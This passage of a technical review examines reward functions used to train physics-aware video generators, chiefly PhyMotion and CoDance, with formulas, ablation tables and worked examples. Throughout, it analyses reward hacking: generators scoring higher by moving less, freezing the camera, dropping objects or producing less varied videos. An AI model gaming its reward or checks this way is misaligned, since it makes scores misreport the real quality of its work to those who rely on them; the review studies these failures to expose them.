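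Zhang and colleagues show failures of their own model. In one clip, two objects change colour after a collision, and in another, an extra ball appears when the original turns. They point out that the reward covers only the path of the moving object, so it does not penalise changes in colour or shape, or what other objects do. A soft ball that should flatten on impact can stay rigid, or a rigid one can flatten, with little effect on the position of its centre. The method suits fluids even less well, because if half of a stream of water splashes to the left and half to the right, its centre is the same as if all of it had fallen straight down.

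Tracking errors go directly into the reward, and they are most likely where the weights are highest. Suppose two balls with a radius of 20 pixels touch, and SAM 2 merges them into one mask for a single frame. The centre jumps 20 pixels to the point of contact, and with a weight of 3 that frame counts as an error of 60. Zhang and colleagues found that tracking both objects at once gave noticeably worse masks, so they track each one in a separate pass. Small errors can also create false collisions. If the centre of a steadily moving ball is off by 3 pixels in a single frame, the computed accelerations are 3, −6 and 3, which can look like a light collision.

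PhysRVG's pseudocode also has no rule for an empty mask, so deleting an object might improve the score, as it might under NewtonRewards' error measures.

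## PhyMotion: scoring human movement in a physics simulator

*PhyMotion* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the whole body in 3D from a clip and scores whether a real person could move that way. A reward based on the path of an object's centre, like PhysRVG's, would miss most of the errors in clips of people, such as a knee that bends backwards or a foot that hovers above the floor. PhyMotion's reward is reference-free. It also ignores the prompt, so it does not measure whether the person did what the prompt described.

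### From video to 3D body

One prompt on the *PhyMotion* project page describes a young martial artist doing a jumping kick. In training, the generator makes 45 frames for such a prompt, or 2.8 seconds of video at the 16 frames per second that the reward assumes.

GVHMR, a network that Shen, Pi and colleagues (2024) built to recover human motion from ordinary video, fits a digital body to the clip. The body model, SMPL-X, has 55 joints and a skin of 20,908 triangles. The reward program then transfers the movement to a human figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics.

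The simulator seems to do less than Huang and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the forces and torques as coming from the MuJoCo figure, but their detailed formulas calculate both directly from the accelerations of the recovered joints. The formulas mainly use MuJoCo for the permitted range of each joint.

### Joints, ground contact and forces

The kinematic score covers the body itself:

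$$F_{\mathrm{kin}} = 1 - \tfrac13\,(v_{\mathrm{vel}} + v_{\mathrm{spen}} + v_{\mathrm{lim}}) .$$

Each $v$ scores a type of violation from 0 to 1. $v_{\mathrm{vel}}$ is how often a joint turns faster than its limit, and $v_{\mathrm{lim}}$ is how often a joint leaves its permitted range. $v_{\mathrm{spen}}$ measures how much the body passes through itself, as when a hand sinks into the chest.

The contact score covers the feet and balance:

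$$F_{\mathrm{con}} = 1 - \tfrac14\,(v_{\mathrm{slip}} + v_{\mathrm{gpen}} + v_{\mathrm{float}} + v_{\mathrm{bal}}) .$$

A foot counts as touching the ground if its lowest point is less than 2 cm above the floor and it moves more slowly than 5 cm per second. The four violations are:

- $v_{\mathrm{slip}}$: how far a touching foot slides.
- $v_{\mathrm{gpen}}$: how deep the feet sink into the floor.
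- $v_{\mathrm{float}}$: how often a foot's speed relative to the pelvis is below 0.6 or above 1.75 times the pelvis's own speed.
- $v_{\mathrm{bal}}$: how far the centre of mass is, horizontally, from the area between the touching ankles, with the full penalty at 50 cm. A frame in which no foot touches the ground also gets the full penalty.

The speed limit in the contact test nearly disables the sliding term. A foot that slides at 30 cm per second moves too fast to count as touching, so $v_{\mathrm{slip}}$ stays at zero. The clip can still lose points for poor balance, but only because the reward treats the foot as airborne.

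The dynamic score covers forces:

$$F_{\mathrm{dyn}} = \tfrac13\,(s_{\tau} + s_{\mathrm{GRF}} + s_{\mathrm{met}}) .$$

For $s_{\mathrm{GRF}}$, the program estimates the force between a 70 kg body and the ground from the acceleration of the centre of mass. The score falls with the share of frames in which the vertical force is above three times body weight or the horizontal force is above half of it. The torque score, $s_\tau$, falls when a joint exceeds its limit, which is 200 N m for the ankle and 400 N m for the hip. The last term measures effort:

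$$s_{\mathrm{met}} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{10000}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \tau_{t,j}\,\|\dot x_{t,j}\|\,\Delta t\Big),$$

where $\tau_{t,j}$ is the torque at joint $j$ in frame $t$, $\dot x_{t,j}$ is the joint's velocity and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. The final reward is the plain average:

$$R_{\mathrm{motion}} = \tfrac13\,(F_{\mathrm{kin}} + F_{\mathrm{con}} + F_{\mathrm{dyn}}) .$$

The mechanics are rough. PhyMotion calculates torque by multiplying a joint's linear acceleration by an inertia of 1 for every joint, so an ankle exceeds its limit only at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. It calculates the centre of mass by averaging the positions of all 55 SMPL-X joints, with the pelvis counted three times. Thirty of these joints are in the fingers, so the hands make up more than half of the total weight. If the code follows the published formula, a hand that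 speeds up by 1.2 m/s between two frames would exceed the horizontal force limit. Many punches would do that, although the real push on the ground from such a light body part is tiny.

### What a person standing still earns

Most of these terms penalise faults that only movement can produce. A person standing still doesn't turn any joint too fast or need large forces, and their centre of mass stays near the ankles. The effort term penalises all movement, whether correct or not. If a person makes the same movement at half the speed, velocities halve and accelerations fall to a quarter, so effort per second falls to an eighth. Effort makes up only a ninth of the total reward, but no term rewards movement to offset it.

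The following table applies the published formulas to three invented clips with no reconstruction errors. The standing person's centre of mass is 5 cm from the line between the ankles.

| Clip | Kinematic | Contact | Dynamic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing and swaying slightly | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Standing completely frozen | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Flawless handstand throughout | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
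| Average clip from Causal Forcing, before training | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The floating test penalizes a frozen person because it divides the foot's relative speed, which is zero, by a number close to zero, giving a ratio below 0.6. A person who sways slightly over planted feet gets a ratio of 1 and avoids the penalty. In both cases, a clip of a person just standing there, regardless of the prompt, scores higher than the average clip from Causal Forcing, one of the two generators that Huang and colleagues trained.

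The handstand gets the full balance penalty because the reward counts support only from the feet. This lowers the total reward by 0.083, more than either generator gained from training. A 30 cm jump keeps both feet off the ground for half a second, or eight of the 45 frames, and lowers the reward by only about 0.015 through the balance term. But training compares clips of the same prompt, so even a small difference can matter if the other clips in the group have similar scores.

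### The DiffusionNFT update

PhyMotion trains the generator with a version of DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, developed for image models. Like GRPO, it generates a group of clips for each prompt, 24 in this case, and compares each clip's reward $R$ with the group's average. It converts the difference into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

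where $Z$ sets the scale. An average clip gets 0.5.

The program then adds noise to the finished clip, as in pretraining, and asks the model to predict the velocity $v$. Let $v_\theta$ be the prediction of the model in training and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ that of the slightly older copy that generated the clips. The method mixes them in two ways:

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta ,$$

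and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tilde r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2 .$$

When the two copies are still identical, the gradient of this loss with respect to $v_\theta$ is $2\beta(2\tilde r - 1)(v_{\mathrm{old}} - v)$. A clip with weight 1 therefore pulls the model towards itself, as in supervised fine-tuning, a clip with weight 0 pushes it away equally hard, and an average clip has no effect. Unlike in DPO, the push away is limited, because the second term reaches its minimum at $v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + (v_{\mathrm{old}} - v)/\beta$.

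DiffusionNFT needs only the finished clip and its score because, unlike GRPO, it does not use the probabilities of the denoising steps. It therefore works with any sampler. On an object-placement test also used for Flow-GRPO, Zheng and colleagues raised an image model's accuracy from 24% to 98% in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 95%. When they removed the part of the training that pushes the model away from bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once.

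Like GRPO, the update does not prevent motion avoidance. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Astrolabe* to fast video generators like those used for PhyMotion. When they trained Causal Forcing on visual quality alone, its videos collapsed into static frames. The visual score rose from 9.48 to 10.92, while a separate motion-quality score fell from 1.69 to 1.58.

### Agreement with human raters

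Before training, Huang and colleagues tested whether the reward matches human judgments. Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips from six generators and chose the better clip, or a tie, on body structure, balance and natural motion. The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and the annotators' choices.

| Score | Correlation with human choices |
|---|---|
| PhyMotion, overall | 0.376 |
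| PhyMotion, dynamic only | 0.358 |
| PhyMotion, kinematic only | 0.353 |
| PhyMotion, contact only | 0.290 |
| VBench-2.0 Human Anatomy | 0.262 |
| VideoAlign, motion quality | 0.161 |
| VideoPhy, physical commonsense | 0.138 |
| VBench Dynamic Degree | −0.135 |

VideoAlign is another name for Liu and colleagues' VideoReward. PhyMotion is clearly better than the other scores on clips of people, although its correlation of 0.376 is still modest. When annotators preferred one clip on body structure, the kinematic score matched their choice 82.9% of the time, while most of the competing scores matched it 50% to 66% of the time.

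Huang and colleagues left out of the comparison any pairs in which both clips had very high feasibility scores. This may favour the reward being tested, because they used its scores to select the pairs. Dynamic Degree also correlates negatively with the raters' preferences, meaning they tended to prefer the clip with less motion, so a reward can agree with them partly by favouring calmer clips.

### Errors in the recovered body

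GVHMR always returns a human body, so it could turn a deformed figure into a normal one and keep the fault from lowering the reward. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 clips with severely distorted anatomy and 50 clean ones, as labelled by three raters. In a random pair of one clean and one distorted clip, the clean clip scores higher 91.3% of the time with PhyMotion, 87.5% with VBench's anatomy measure and 73.2% with VideoAlign's motion score. Severe distortions evidently disturb the recovered movement enough to lower the reward.

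Another test used motion-capture recordings of real people, distorted by varying amounts. Each movement was scored directly, then rendered as a video, recovered from that video with GVHMR and scored again. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.874 overall and 0.790 for contact. The distortions were smooth over time and the rendered bodies always had the right limbs, so the test doesn't cover the flicker or missing legs seen in some generated clips.

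Contact is the least reliable of the three scores, as expected given the 2 cm limit for a touching foot. *PhysHMR* (2025) lists floating feet as a typical artefact of methods such as GVHMR, so a correct step in the video can lose points because of a reconstruction error. The reward also assumes a flat floor. On six recordings of real people climbing stairs, the contact score averaged 0.75, and it rose to 0.90 when Huang and colleagues added the stairs to the simulator.

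### Training two generators

Huang and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter versions of Wan that need only a few denoising steps. FastWan generates all frames together, while Causal Forcing generates a few at a time in order. They trained for 330 steps on about 21,000 prompts describing human movement.

| Measure | Causal Forcing | FastWan |
|---|---|---|
| PhyMotion kinematic | 0.927 → 0.982 | 0.908 → 0.982 |
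| PhyMotion contact | 0.739 → 0.809 | 0.734 → 0.805 |
| PhyMotion dynamic | 0.948 → 0.988 | 0.916 → 0.952 |
| VideoPhy physical commonsense | 4.06 → 4.29 | 3.90 → 4.39 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 1.241 → 1.313 | 1.307 → 1.318 |
| VBench-2.0 Human Anatomy | 0.886 → 0.951 | 0.876 → 0.867 |
| VBench Dynamic Degree | 0.631 → 0.411 | 0.928 → 0.420 |

The gains in PhyMotion's own scores show only that the optimisation worked. Huang and colleagues report that Causal Forcing's overall score rose 3.5% to 0.902, but its three scores average 0.926, which would be a 6.3% gain.

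The score from VideoPhy, a held-out evaluator, rose by 5.7% on Causal Forcing and 12.6% on FastWan. But VideoPhy's correlation with human choices is only 0.138, so these gains are weak evidence of better human motion. Combining the reward's three scores does seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues trained Causal Forcing for 120 steps on only one of them, its VideoPhy score ended between 3.74 and 3.91, below that of the untrained model. With the full reward, it reached 4.12 in the same number of steps.

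Human preference is better evidence. Annotators compared 1,487 pairs of clips from seven models without knowing which model had made each clip. Huang and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Training raised Causal Forcing's rating from 1553 to 1621, a gain that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model. The trained model rated 17 points above the much larger Wan2.2-14B, but the ratings have standard errors of 11 and 13 points, so the two are about level.

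Excluding pairs in which both clips had very high scores may have increased the Elo gain. Most of the model's clips score high after training, so the exclusion mainly removes its comparisons with the best clips from other models. Annotators also saw the prompt but were not asked whether the clip followed it. A clip of a person standing still could win on body structure, balance and even natural motion. Motion avoidance could therefore explain part of the gain.

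### Less motion, more completed actions

Dynamic Degree fell by 35% on Causal Forcing and by 55% on FastWan. When Huang and colleagues trained Causal Forcing on VideoAlign's motion score under the same settings, it fell much less, from 0.631 to 0.570, so training itself does not explain the larger drops. They suggest that these reflect both fewer artefacts and more conservative motion. They also ran two further tests on Causal Forcing.

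In the action-execution test, Gemini received each clip with its prompt and judged whether the person performed the requested action fully, partly or not at all.

| Generator | Dynamic Degree | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing | 0.631 | 13.9% | 40.4% | 45.7% |
| Causal Forcing + PhyMotion | 0.411 | 21.5% | 36.3% | 42.3% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.598 | 11.4% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
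| Wan2.2-14B | 0.393 | 34.4% | 36.3% | 29.3% |

Full execution rose by 7.6 points, whereas it should have fallen if the model had learned to skip actions in general. A low Dynamic Degree also does not necessarily mean avoidance, since Wan2.2-14B has the least motion in the table and completes the most actions.

However, this result is an average over all prompts. The model could fully execute more squats and arm raises while simplifying handstands and jumping kicks, where the reward favors simpler movement more strongly. Gemini's three categories may also miss a reduction in the size of a movement, because a low kick can still be classed as a kick. The paper does not give the number of clips or check Gemini's judgments against people's. In Furuta and colleagues' study, an older Gemini model accepted far more clips than people did.

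Three raters judged the pacing of 250 clips from each version of Causal Forcing. The share with normal pacing barely changed, from 88% to 87%. Clips that were too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%, and clips that were too slow rose from 3% to 8%. These results rule out a widespread collapse into static video. The rise in slow clips, from about 8 to 20 out of 250, is probably too large to be chance, and is what one would expect from a reward that penalises effort.

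The change in pacing is smaller than the fall in Dynamic Degree. VBench counts a clip as dynamic if its optical flow passes a threshold. About 22 more clips in every 100 fell below that threshold, but raters found only 5 more in 100 too slow. Some of the missing motion may have been jitter, and some may have been camera movement. GVHMR can recover a person's path through the world, but PhyMotion scores the path relative to the camera. If the camera pans by one degree per second, the planted foot of a person four metres away appears to move at 7 cm per second, which is too fast to count as touching the ground. The generator can therefore get a higher score by keeping the camera still, which lowers Dynamic Degree without changing what the person does. Huang and colleagues did not measure camera motion before and after training.

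They also didn't run either test on FastWan, which lost the most motion. Its original clips had the highest Dynamic Degree and the worst flicker score in the comparison, so much of the lost motion may have been jitter. However, its anatomy score fell slightly, people haven't rated its clips after training, and nobody has checked whether they still show the requested actions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some clips from their trained models suppress motion or simplify difficult actions, and attribute one example to reward hacking. The most useful addition would be separate execution rates for jumps, handstands and floor exercises, because the reward penalises these actions even when they are performed perfectly.

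## CoDance: rewarding agreement with a real continuation

CoDance scores each generated video by how closely it matches footage of what really happened next in the training scene, whereas PhyMotion's reward has no example of the correct motion to compare a clip with. In *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two parts of one model together, a language model that rewrites the prompt and a generator that makes the video. One of the two rewards comes from the measures of Physics-IQ Verified, which is also the main test of the result.

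### Physics-IQ Verified

The benchmark keeps the 66 filmed experiments and four measures of the original Physics-IQ: spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted spatial overlap with the real motion, and pixel error, here called reconstruction. A ball that takes the right path a second late scores well on spatial overlap but badly on spatiotemporal overlap, which compares the videos frame by frame. Weighted spatial overlap counts how often motion occurs at each pixel, which Motamed and colleagues explain separates a pendulum that keeps crossing the same place from a ball that passes once.

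As in the original test, the agreement between two real takes sets the top of the scale, but Rädsch and colleagues apply it to each scene separately. For scene $n$ the score is

$$s_n = \frac14\left[\min\!\Big(1,\frac{e_n^{\mathrm{take\,2}}}{e_n^{\mathrm{gen}}}\Big) + \sum_{M}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{v_n^M}{r_n^M}\Big)\right],$$

where $v_n^M$ is the generated video's overlap with the first take on measure $M$, $r_n^M$ is the second take's overlap with the first, and $e$ is the pixel error. If the two takes overlap by 0.6 and the generated video by 0.3, the video gets 50% on that measure. The original test divided by averages over the whole dataset, so an experiment whose takes differ a lot could never reach full marks, while a very repeatable one could exceed them.

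Li and Wang (2026) note in *What One Sample Cannot See* that 14 of the 66 second takes filmed from the centre are exact copies of the first takes. A copy has no pixel error, so the published formula would give every imperfect video of those scenes a reconstruction score of zero.

Rädsch and colleagues' audit found 69 unclear or wrong prompts among the 198, or 34.8%. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, although the brush rotates, not the platform. In 59 videos, something unrelated to the experiment counted as motion, such as the tool that releases a falling object. They corrected the prompts and froze the reference footage in the affected area or after the event ended. They reported that 57.6% of samples needed at least one fix, but 20 videos needed both fixes, so their counts give 108 of 198, or 54.5%.

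They also gave every prompt standard instructions, such as a fixed camera and no extra actions. On the cleaned footage, better prompts raised Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, the model that CoDance starts from, from 23.3 to 29.1. Wan 2.2 fell from 34.8 to 32.2. Across six generators, the rankings under the original and revised tests had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order; 4 of the 15 pairs of generators swapped order. The new formula alone changed no ranks, so the prompts and the cleaned footage caused the swaps.

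### A reasoner and a generator

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single architecture that joins a language model to a diffusion-based video generator. In CoDance, the language model, called the reasoner, takes the first image and the prompt, predicts what should happen, and writes a more detailed prompt. The generator receives the reasoner's internal features for that text. Training the reasoner therefore changes both the wording of the detailed prompt and the features the generator receives.

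Hu and colleagues collected about 1,000 public clips of physical events filmed with a fixed camera, 254 clips they filmed themselves, and about 3,000 clips of robots. None of these clips appear in the tests. They first fine-tuned the two parts separately, training the reasoner to imitate prompt rewrites by GPT-5.6 Sol and the generator on the real videos.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the reasoner writes eight prompts for each of 16 scenes, and the generator makes eight videos from each prompt, 1,024 in all. GRPO then updates the reasoner and the generator in the same step.

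### Motion overlap and point tracks

The motion-overlap reward is the plain average of the four measures against a single real clip, without the division by a second take:

$$r = \tfrac14\big(\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{spatial}} + \mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{spatiotemporal}} + \mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{weighted}} + 1 - \mathrm{MSE}\big).$$

The trajectory reward follows a grid of points through both videos with the tracking network CoTracker3. PhysRVG reduces an object to its centre, whereas a grid can also register rotation and changes of shape. The reward averages three scores. The geometry score compares the distance $d$ between two points in the generated video with their distance $d^*$ in the real one:

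$$m_{\mathrm{geom}} = 1 - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|d-d^*| + \big|e^{-d/s}-e^{-d^*/s}\big|\,\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the grid spacing, and all distances are fractions of the frame's diagonal. The exponential term makes the score sensitive to contact. If $s$ is 0.05, the term is 0.63 when two points should touch but stay 0.05 apart, and almost zero when they should be 0.50 apart but are 0.55 apart.

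The timing score compares when pairs of points come closest to each other, as a fraction of the clip's length. The displacement score compares how far and in which direction each moving point has travelled by the end, after subtracting any movement shared by the whole picture.

### Credit for the prompt and for the video

A bad video can come from a bad prompt or from a bad attempt at a good one. CoDance separates the two by comparing each video only with the seven others made from the same prompt. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the overlap reward for prompt $i$, and $\mu_i'$ and $\sigma_i'$ are those of the trajectory reward $r'$, the generator's signal for video $j$ is

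$$\tilde R_{ij} = \frac12\left(\frac{r_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \frac{r'_{ij}-\mu'_i}{\sigma'_i}\right).$$

For the reasoner, the program averages the raw rewards of each prompt's eight videos, then standardises these averages across the scene's eight prompts. It uses raw rewards because rewards standardised within each prompt always average zero. For example, if one prompt's videos get 0.2 and 0.4 and another's get 0.6 and 0.8, standardising within each prompt gives −1 and +1 for both, but the raw averages of 0.3 and 0.7 show which prompt is better. Finally, the program rescales both signals over the whole batch.

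Standardising the two rewards separately gives them equal influence. Otherwise, if overlap rewards in a group ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and trajectory rewards from 0.90 to 0.94, overlap would account for almost all the differences in the combined reward. But standardising also means that tiny differences, including those caused by tracking errors, can count as much as large ones.

In Hu and colleagues' ablations, training with the overlap reward alone gave a score of 42.8 on Physics-IQ Verified, and training with the trajectory reward alone gave 40.1. Adding the two rewards before standardising gave 41.3, worse than overlap alone. Standardising them separately raised the score to 43.9 when done for videos only, 43.3 for prompts only and 48.3 for both. Hu and colleagues did not train with the overlap reward alone under the full two-level scheme, so it is unclear how much the trajectory reward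 contributes to the final score.

### Most of the gain comes from the prompt

All four reinforcement-learning versions in the table start from the fine-tuned model and use the same number of videos and updates.

| Training | Spatial | Spatiotemporal | Weighted spatial | Reconstruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cosmos3-Nano) | 45.2 | 26.5 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
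| + generator only | 51.2 | 34.2 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 39.3 |
| + reasoner only | 50.4 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 42.0 |
| + reasoner, then generator | 55.0 | 43.1 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| + both together (CoDance) | 60.2 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |

The joint result is high for this test. In July 2026, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* reported 40.4 for its own model, the best of the open models it compared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later reached 44.5 in *SPAR* (2026) without training, by generating three videos with MiniMax-H3 and using a reward to pick one. A random pick scored 40.6, so selecting by reward added 3.9 points.

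Hu and colleagues also combined parts from different stages of training.

| Reasoner | Generator | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 34.8 |
| Original | CoDance | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuned | CoDance | 37.0 |
| CoDance | Original | 45.4 |
| CoDance | Fine-tuned | 46.0 |
| CoDance | CoDance | 48.3 |

Training both the reasoner and the generator raises the score by 13.5 points. Training only the reasoner raises it by 10.6, and training only the generator raises it by 2.8. Most of the reasoner's contribution comes from its text rather than its features. With the trained generator, switching only the text to the trained reasoner's raises the score from 37.6 to 45.4, and switching the features as well raises it to 48.3.

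The original generator could therefore already produce much better motion when the prompt described it well. The whole system's improvement is still real, because the reasoner has to predict the event from one picture. But most of the improvement comes from a language model predicting better, and only a small part comes from the generator learning better dynamics.

Longer prompts alone do not explain the gain. When Rädsch and colleagues had the language model Opus 4.8 expand the prompts for Cosmos3-Nano, the score rose by only about one point. The reasoner must have learned something more specific, either about physical events or about the wording that this generator responds to.

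### The generator trained alone

Generator-only training, the closest match to the other methods in this field, added only 1.7 points to the fine-tuning score. That gain may be noise, since Rädsch and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points across four runs of the original Cosmos3-Nano, and Hu and colleagues report one score for each version. The 10.7-point gain from joint training is far too large to be noise of that size.

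The separate measures changed more than the total. Spatial overlap rose by 6.9 points and weighted overlap by 5.4, but spatiotemporal overlap fell by 3.8. Motamed and colleagues interpret good spatial overlap with poor spatiotemporal overlap as motion in the right place at the wrong time.

It could also mean less motion. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the generator-only version leaves objects nearly stationary on a rotating platform, while the jointly trained model turns them. Spatial overlap can rise when a model removes motion, because motion in the wrong place lowers the score. Suppose the real motion covers 100 pixels and the generated motion covers 300, of which 80 are correct. The overlap is 80/320, or 0.25. If the generated motion shrinks to 100 pixels, of which 60 are correct, the overlap rises to 60/140, or 0.43, even though the video captures less of the real motion.

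One example does not show how common this is. Hu and colleagues do not report Dynamic Degree or any other measure of the amount of motion for any version, so their scores cannot distinguish a drop in stray movements from a drop in correct ones.

### Why the reconstruction score fell

CoDance ended below its starting point only on reconstruction, where it scored 34.5, compared with 36.3 for the original model and 35.6 after fine-tuning. The reward provided little incentive to improve reconstruction. In Rädsch and colleagues' tests, the average pixel error of Cosmos3-Nano was about 0.008, so the reward's $1-\mathrm{MSE}$ term is about 0.99 for almost any video.

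Suppose training halves the error from 0.008 to 0.004 in a scene where the second take has an error of 0.002. The benchmark's reconstruction score doubles from 25% to 50%, which adds more than six points to the scene's total. But the reward rises by only 0.001, the same as if a single overlap measure had increased by 0.004. Standardising cannot correct this imbalance because the program averages the four terms first.

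The drop may even be weak evidence against motion avoidance. A misplaced object causes more pixel error than a missing one, so a model that attempts more of the motion can score worse on reconstruction but better on overlap.

### A separate judge and robot tasks

A model trained on three overlap measures should improve on a test that counts the same three. Hu and colleagues therefore added a judge that played no part in the reward, GPT-5.6 Luna. It sees 20 frames from the generated video beside matching frames from both real takes and gives five marks from 1 to 5. With $e$ for showing the right event, $t$ for the right paths, $p$ for physical plausibility, $c$ for coherence over time and $s$ for consistent objects, the score is

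$$q = 25\left[\min\!\Big(\frac{e+t}{2},\,\frac{2p+c+s}{4}\Big) - 1\right].$$

The minimum guards against motion avoidance. A flawless still picture could score 5 for $p$, $c$ and $s$, but its total is zero if it scores 1 for the event and the paths.

The judge's average score rose from 31.7 for the original model to 42.3 after fine-tuning and 61.4 for CoDance. Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator from ByteDance, scored 41.9. The gain makes it unlikely that CoDance merely exploited quirks in the motion masks. But the judge also gives higher scores to videos that agree with the filmed outcome, so it shares the reward's main assumption. The physical plausibility score, which is less tied to the recording, rose from 40.4 to 66.2 on a 100-point scale. Hu and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with human ratings, and they report no judge score for the generator-only version.

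On RBench, a test of robot videos scored by GPT-5, CoDance averaged 67.9, compared with 58.7 for the original model and 61.5 after fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain over fine-tuning came from the categories organised by task, which rose by 11.4 points on average, while those organised by type of robot rose by 0.25. The robot clips used in training came from a dataset that RBench's developers released with the test, so RBench doesn't test CoDance on unfamiliar kinds of footage.

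The robot-planning results test the reward less directly. Hu and colleagues froze CoDance and trained a small network to turn its internal features into robot actions, without producing a video. They tested it in simulation on two tasks from the WorldArena benchmark. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) describes one as turning and positioning a bottle and the other as pressing a bell until it clicks. Hu and colleagues later added three more tasks.

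| Task | Original | Fine-tuned | CoDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust bottle | 15% | 21% | 34% |
| Click bell | 13% | 24% | 49% |
| Lift pot | 13% | not reported | 37% |
| Press stapler | 29% | not reported | 41% |
| Shake bottle | 5% | not reported | 49% |

On the first two tasks, the average rose from 14.0% to 22.5% with fine-tuning and 41.5% with CoDance. The fine-tuned model had seen the same training videos, so the extra 19 points probably come from the reinforcement learning. The robot has to move to ring a bell, so this is good evidence that the training improved something useful. Each figure for the two WorldArena tasks covers 100 attempts from only ten starting positions, so it is less precise than a figure from 100 independent attempts. The results also don't show how much the generator itself improved, because its features depend on the reasoner's prompt.

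### What a still clip earns

A motionless video scores zero for spatial and weighted overlap whenever something moves in the real clip. But Li and Wang point out that Physics-IQ's spatiotemporal measure gives a frame full marks if nothing moves in either video, so a motionless video earns credit for every frame in which the real clip is also still.

In this example, a real ball rolls for two seconds and then rests for three. The table gives invented overlaps for four generated clips. We assume that CoDance's reward keeps the rule about quiet frames.

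| Generated clip | Spatial | Spatiotemporal | Weighted | Overlap reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly right path and timing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Roughly right path, but rolls slowly for five seconds | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Wrong path, and never stops | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

A good attempt beats the still clip easily, but a bad one can lose to it. Li and Wang derive the point at which stillness pays for a single frame. Let $p$ be the probability that the real frame contains motion and $J$ the expected overlap if the generator also shows motion. A still frame scores $1-p$ on average and a moving one scores $pJ$, so staying still is at least as good when

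$$p \le \frac{1}{1+J}.$$

With $J = 0.3$, a generator should show motion only if it is at least 77% certain that something moves. In the original Physics-IQ, 19 of the 66 centre-view scenes have no motion in at least half of their frames, and on those scenes a frozen picture scored as well as ordinary generated videos. The audit probably made it easier for a frozen picture to score well, because freezing the reference after an event ends creates more frames without motion.

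The trajectory reward chooses the moving points from the real video, so a generator cannot avoid the comparison by producing no motion. But an object that never moves still gets a better displacement score than one that travels the right distance more than 60° off course, because the still object ends up closer to the correct place. The reward also uses only points visible in both videos, so an object that vanishes may drop out of the calculation, though the overlap reward would still penalise the missing motion.

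These incentives are strongest in scenes where most attempts are badly wrong, because training compares a clip only with others from the same prompt. A better prompt makes good attempts more common, which may be why joint training avoided the problem in the platform example. However, the quiet-frame explanation does not fully fit that example. If the platform turns throughout the clip, a still video gets no reward for quiet frames, so the generator would have had to learn to avoid motion from other scenes.

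### One recording, several valid outcomes

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding agreement with a single reference can penalise a physically valid alternative, and that a match does not guarantee correct physics. PISA's rewards had the same weakness and narrowed the range of landing times.

Li and Wang show that this follows from the form of the score. For all of Physics-IQ's measures, the average distance between a generated video $X$ and the recording $y$ splits into two parts:

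$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X,y) = K + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X').$$

$K$ measures how well the model's whole range of predictions fits the recording, and $X'$ is another video generated from the same input. A model can therefore improve its score by making its videos more alike, even if $K$ gets somewhat worse. Suppose a ball ends at −1 or +1 with equal probability and the score is the squared distance. A model that reproduces both outcomes with the right probabilities has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. A model that always puts the ball at 0, where it never lands, has an error of 1.

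To test this on real generators, Li and Wang reduced sampling to two denoising steps, which blurs objects and makes them stop early. CogVideoX's original Physics-IQ score rose by 5.5 points, but a corrected score, which subtracts half the distance between two videos generated for the same scene, fell by 13.1. Two-step sampling also raised the official scores of CogVideoX and a Cosmos 3 model on Physics-IQ Verified and lowered their corrected scores.

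CoDance's reward compares every video with one recording, so it creates the same incentive. Hu and colleagues do not report how much the model's videos of a scene differ from one another before and after training. The 64 videos that training produces for each scene would be enough to measure this variation.

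## When scores rise because videos move less

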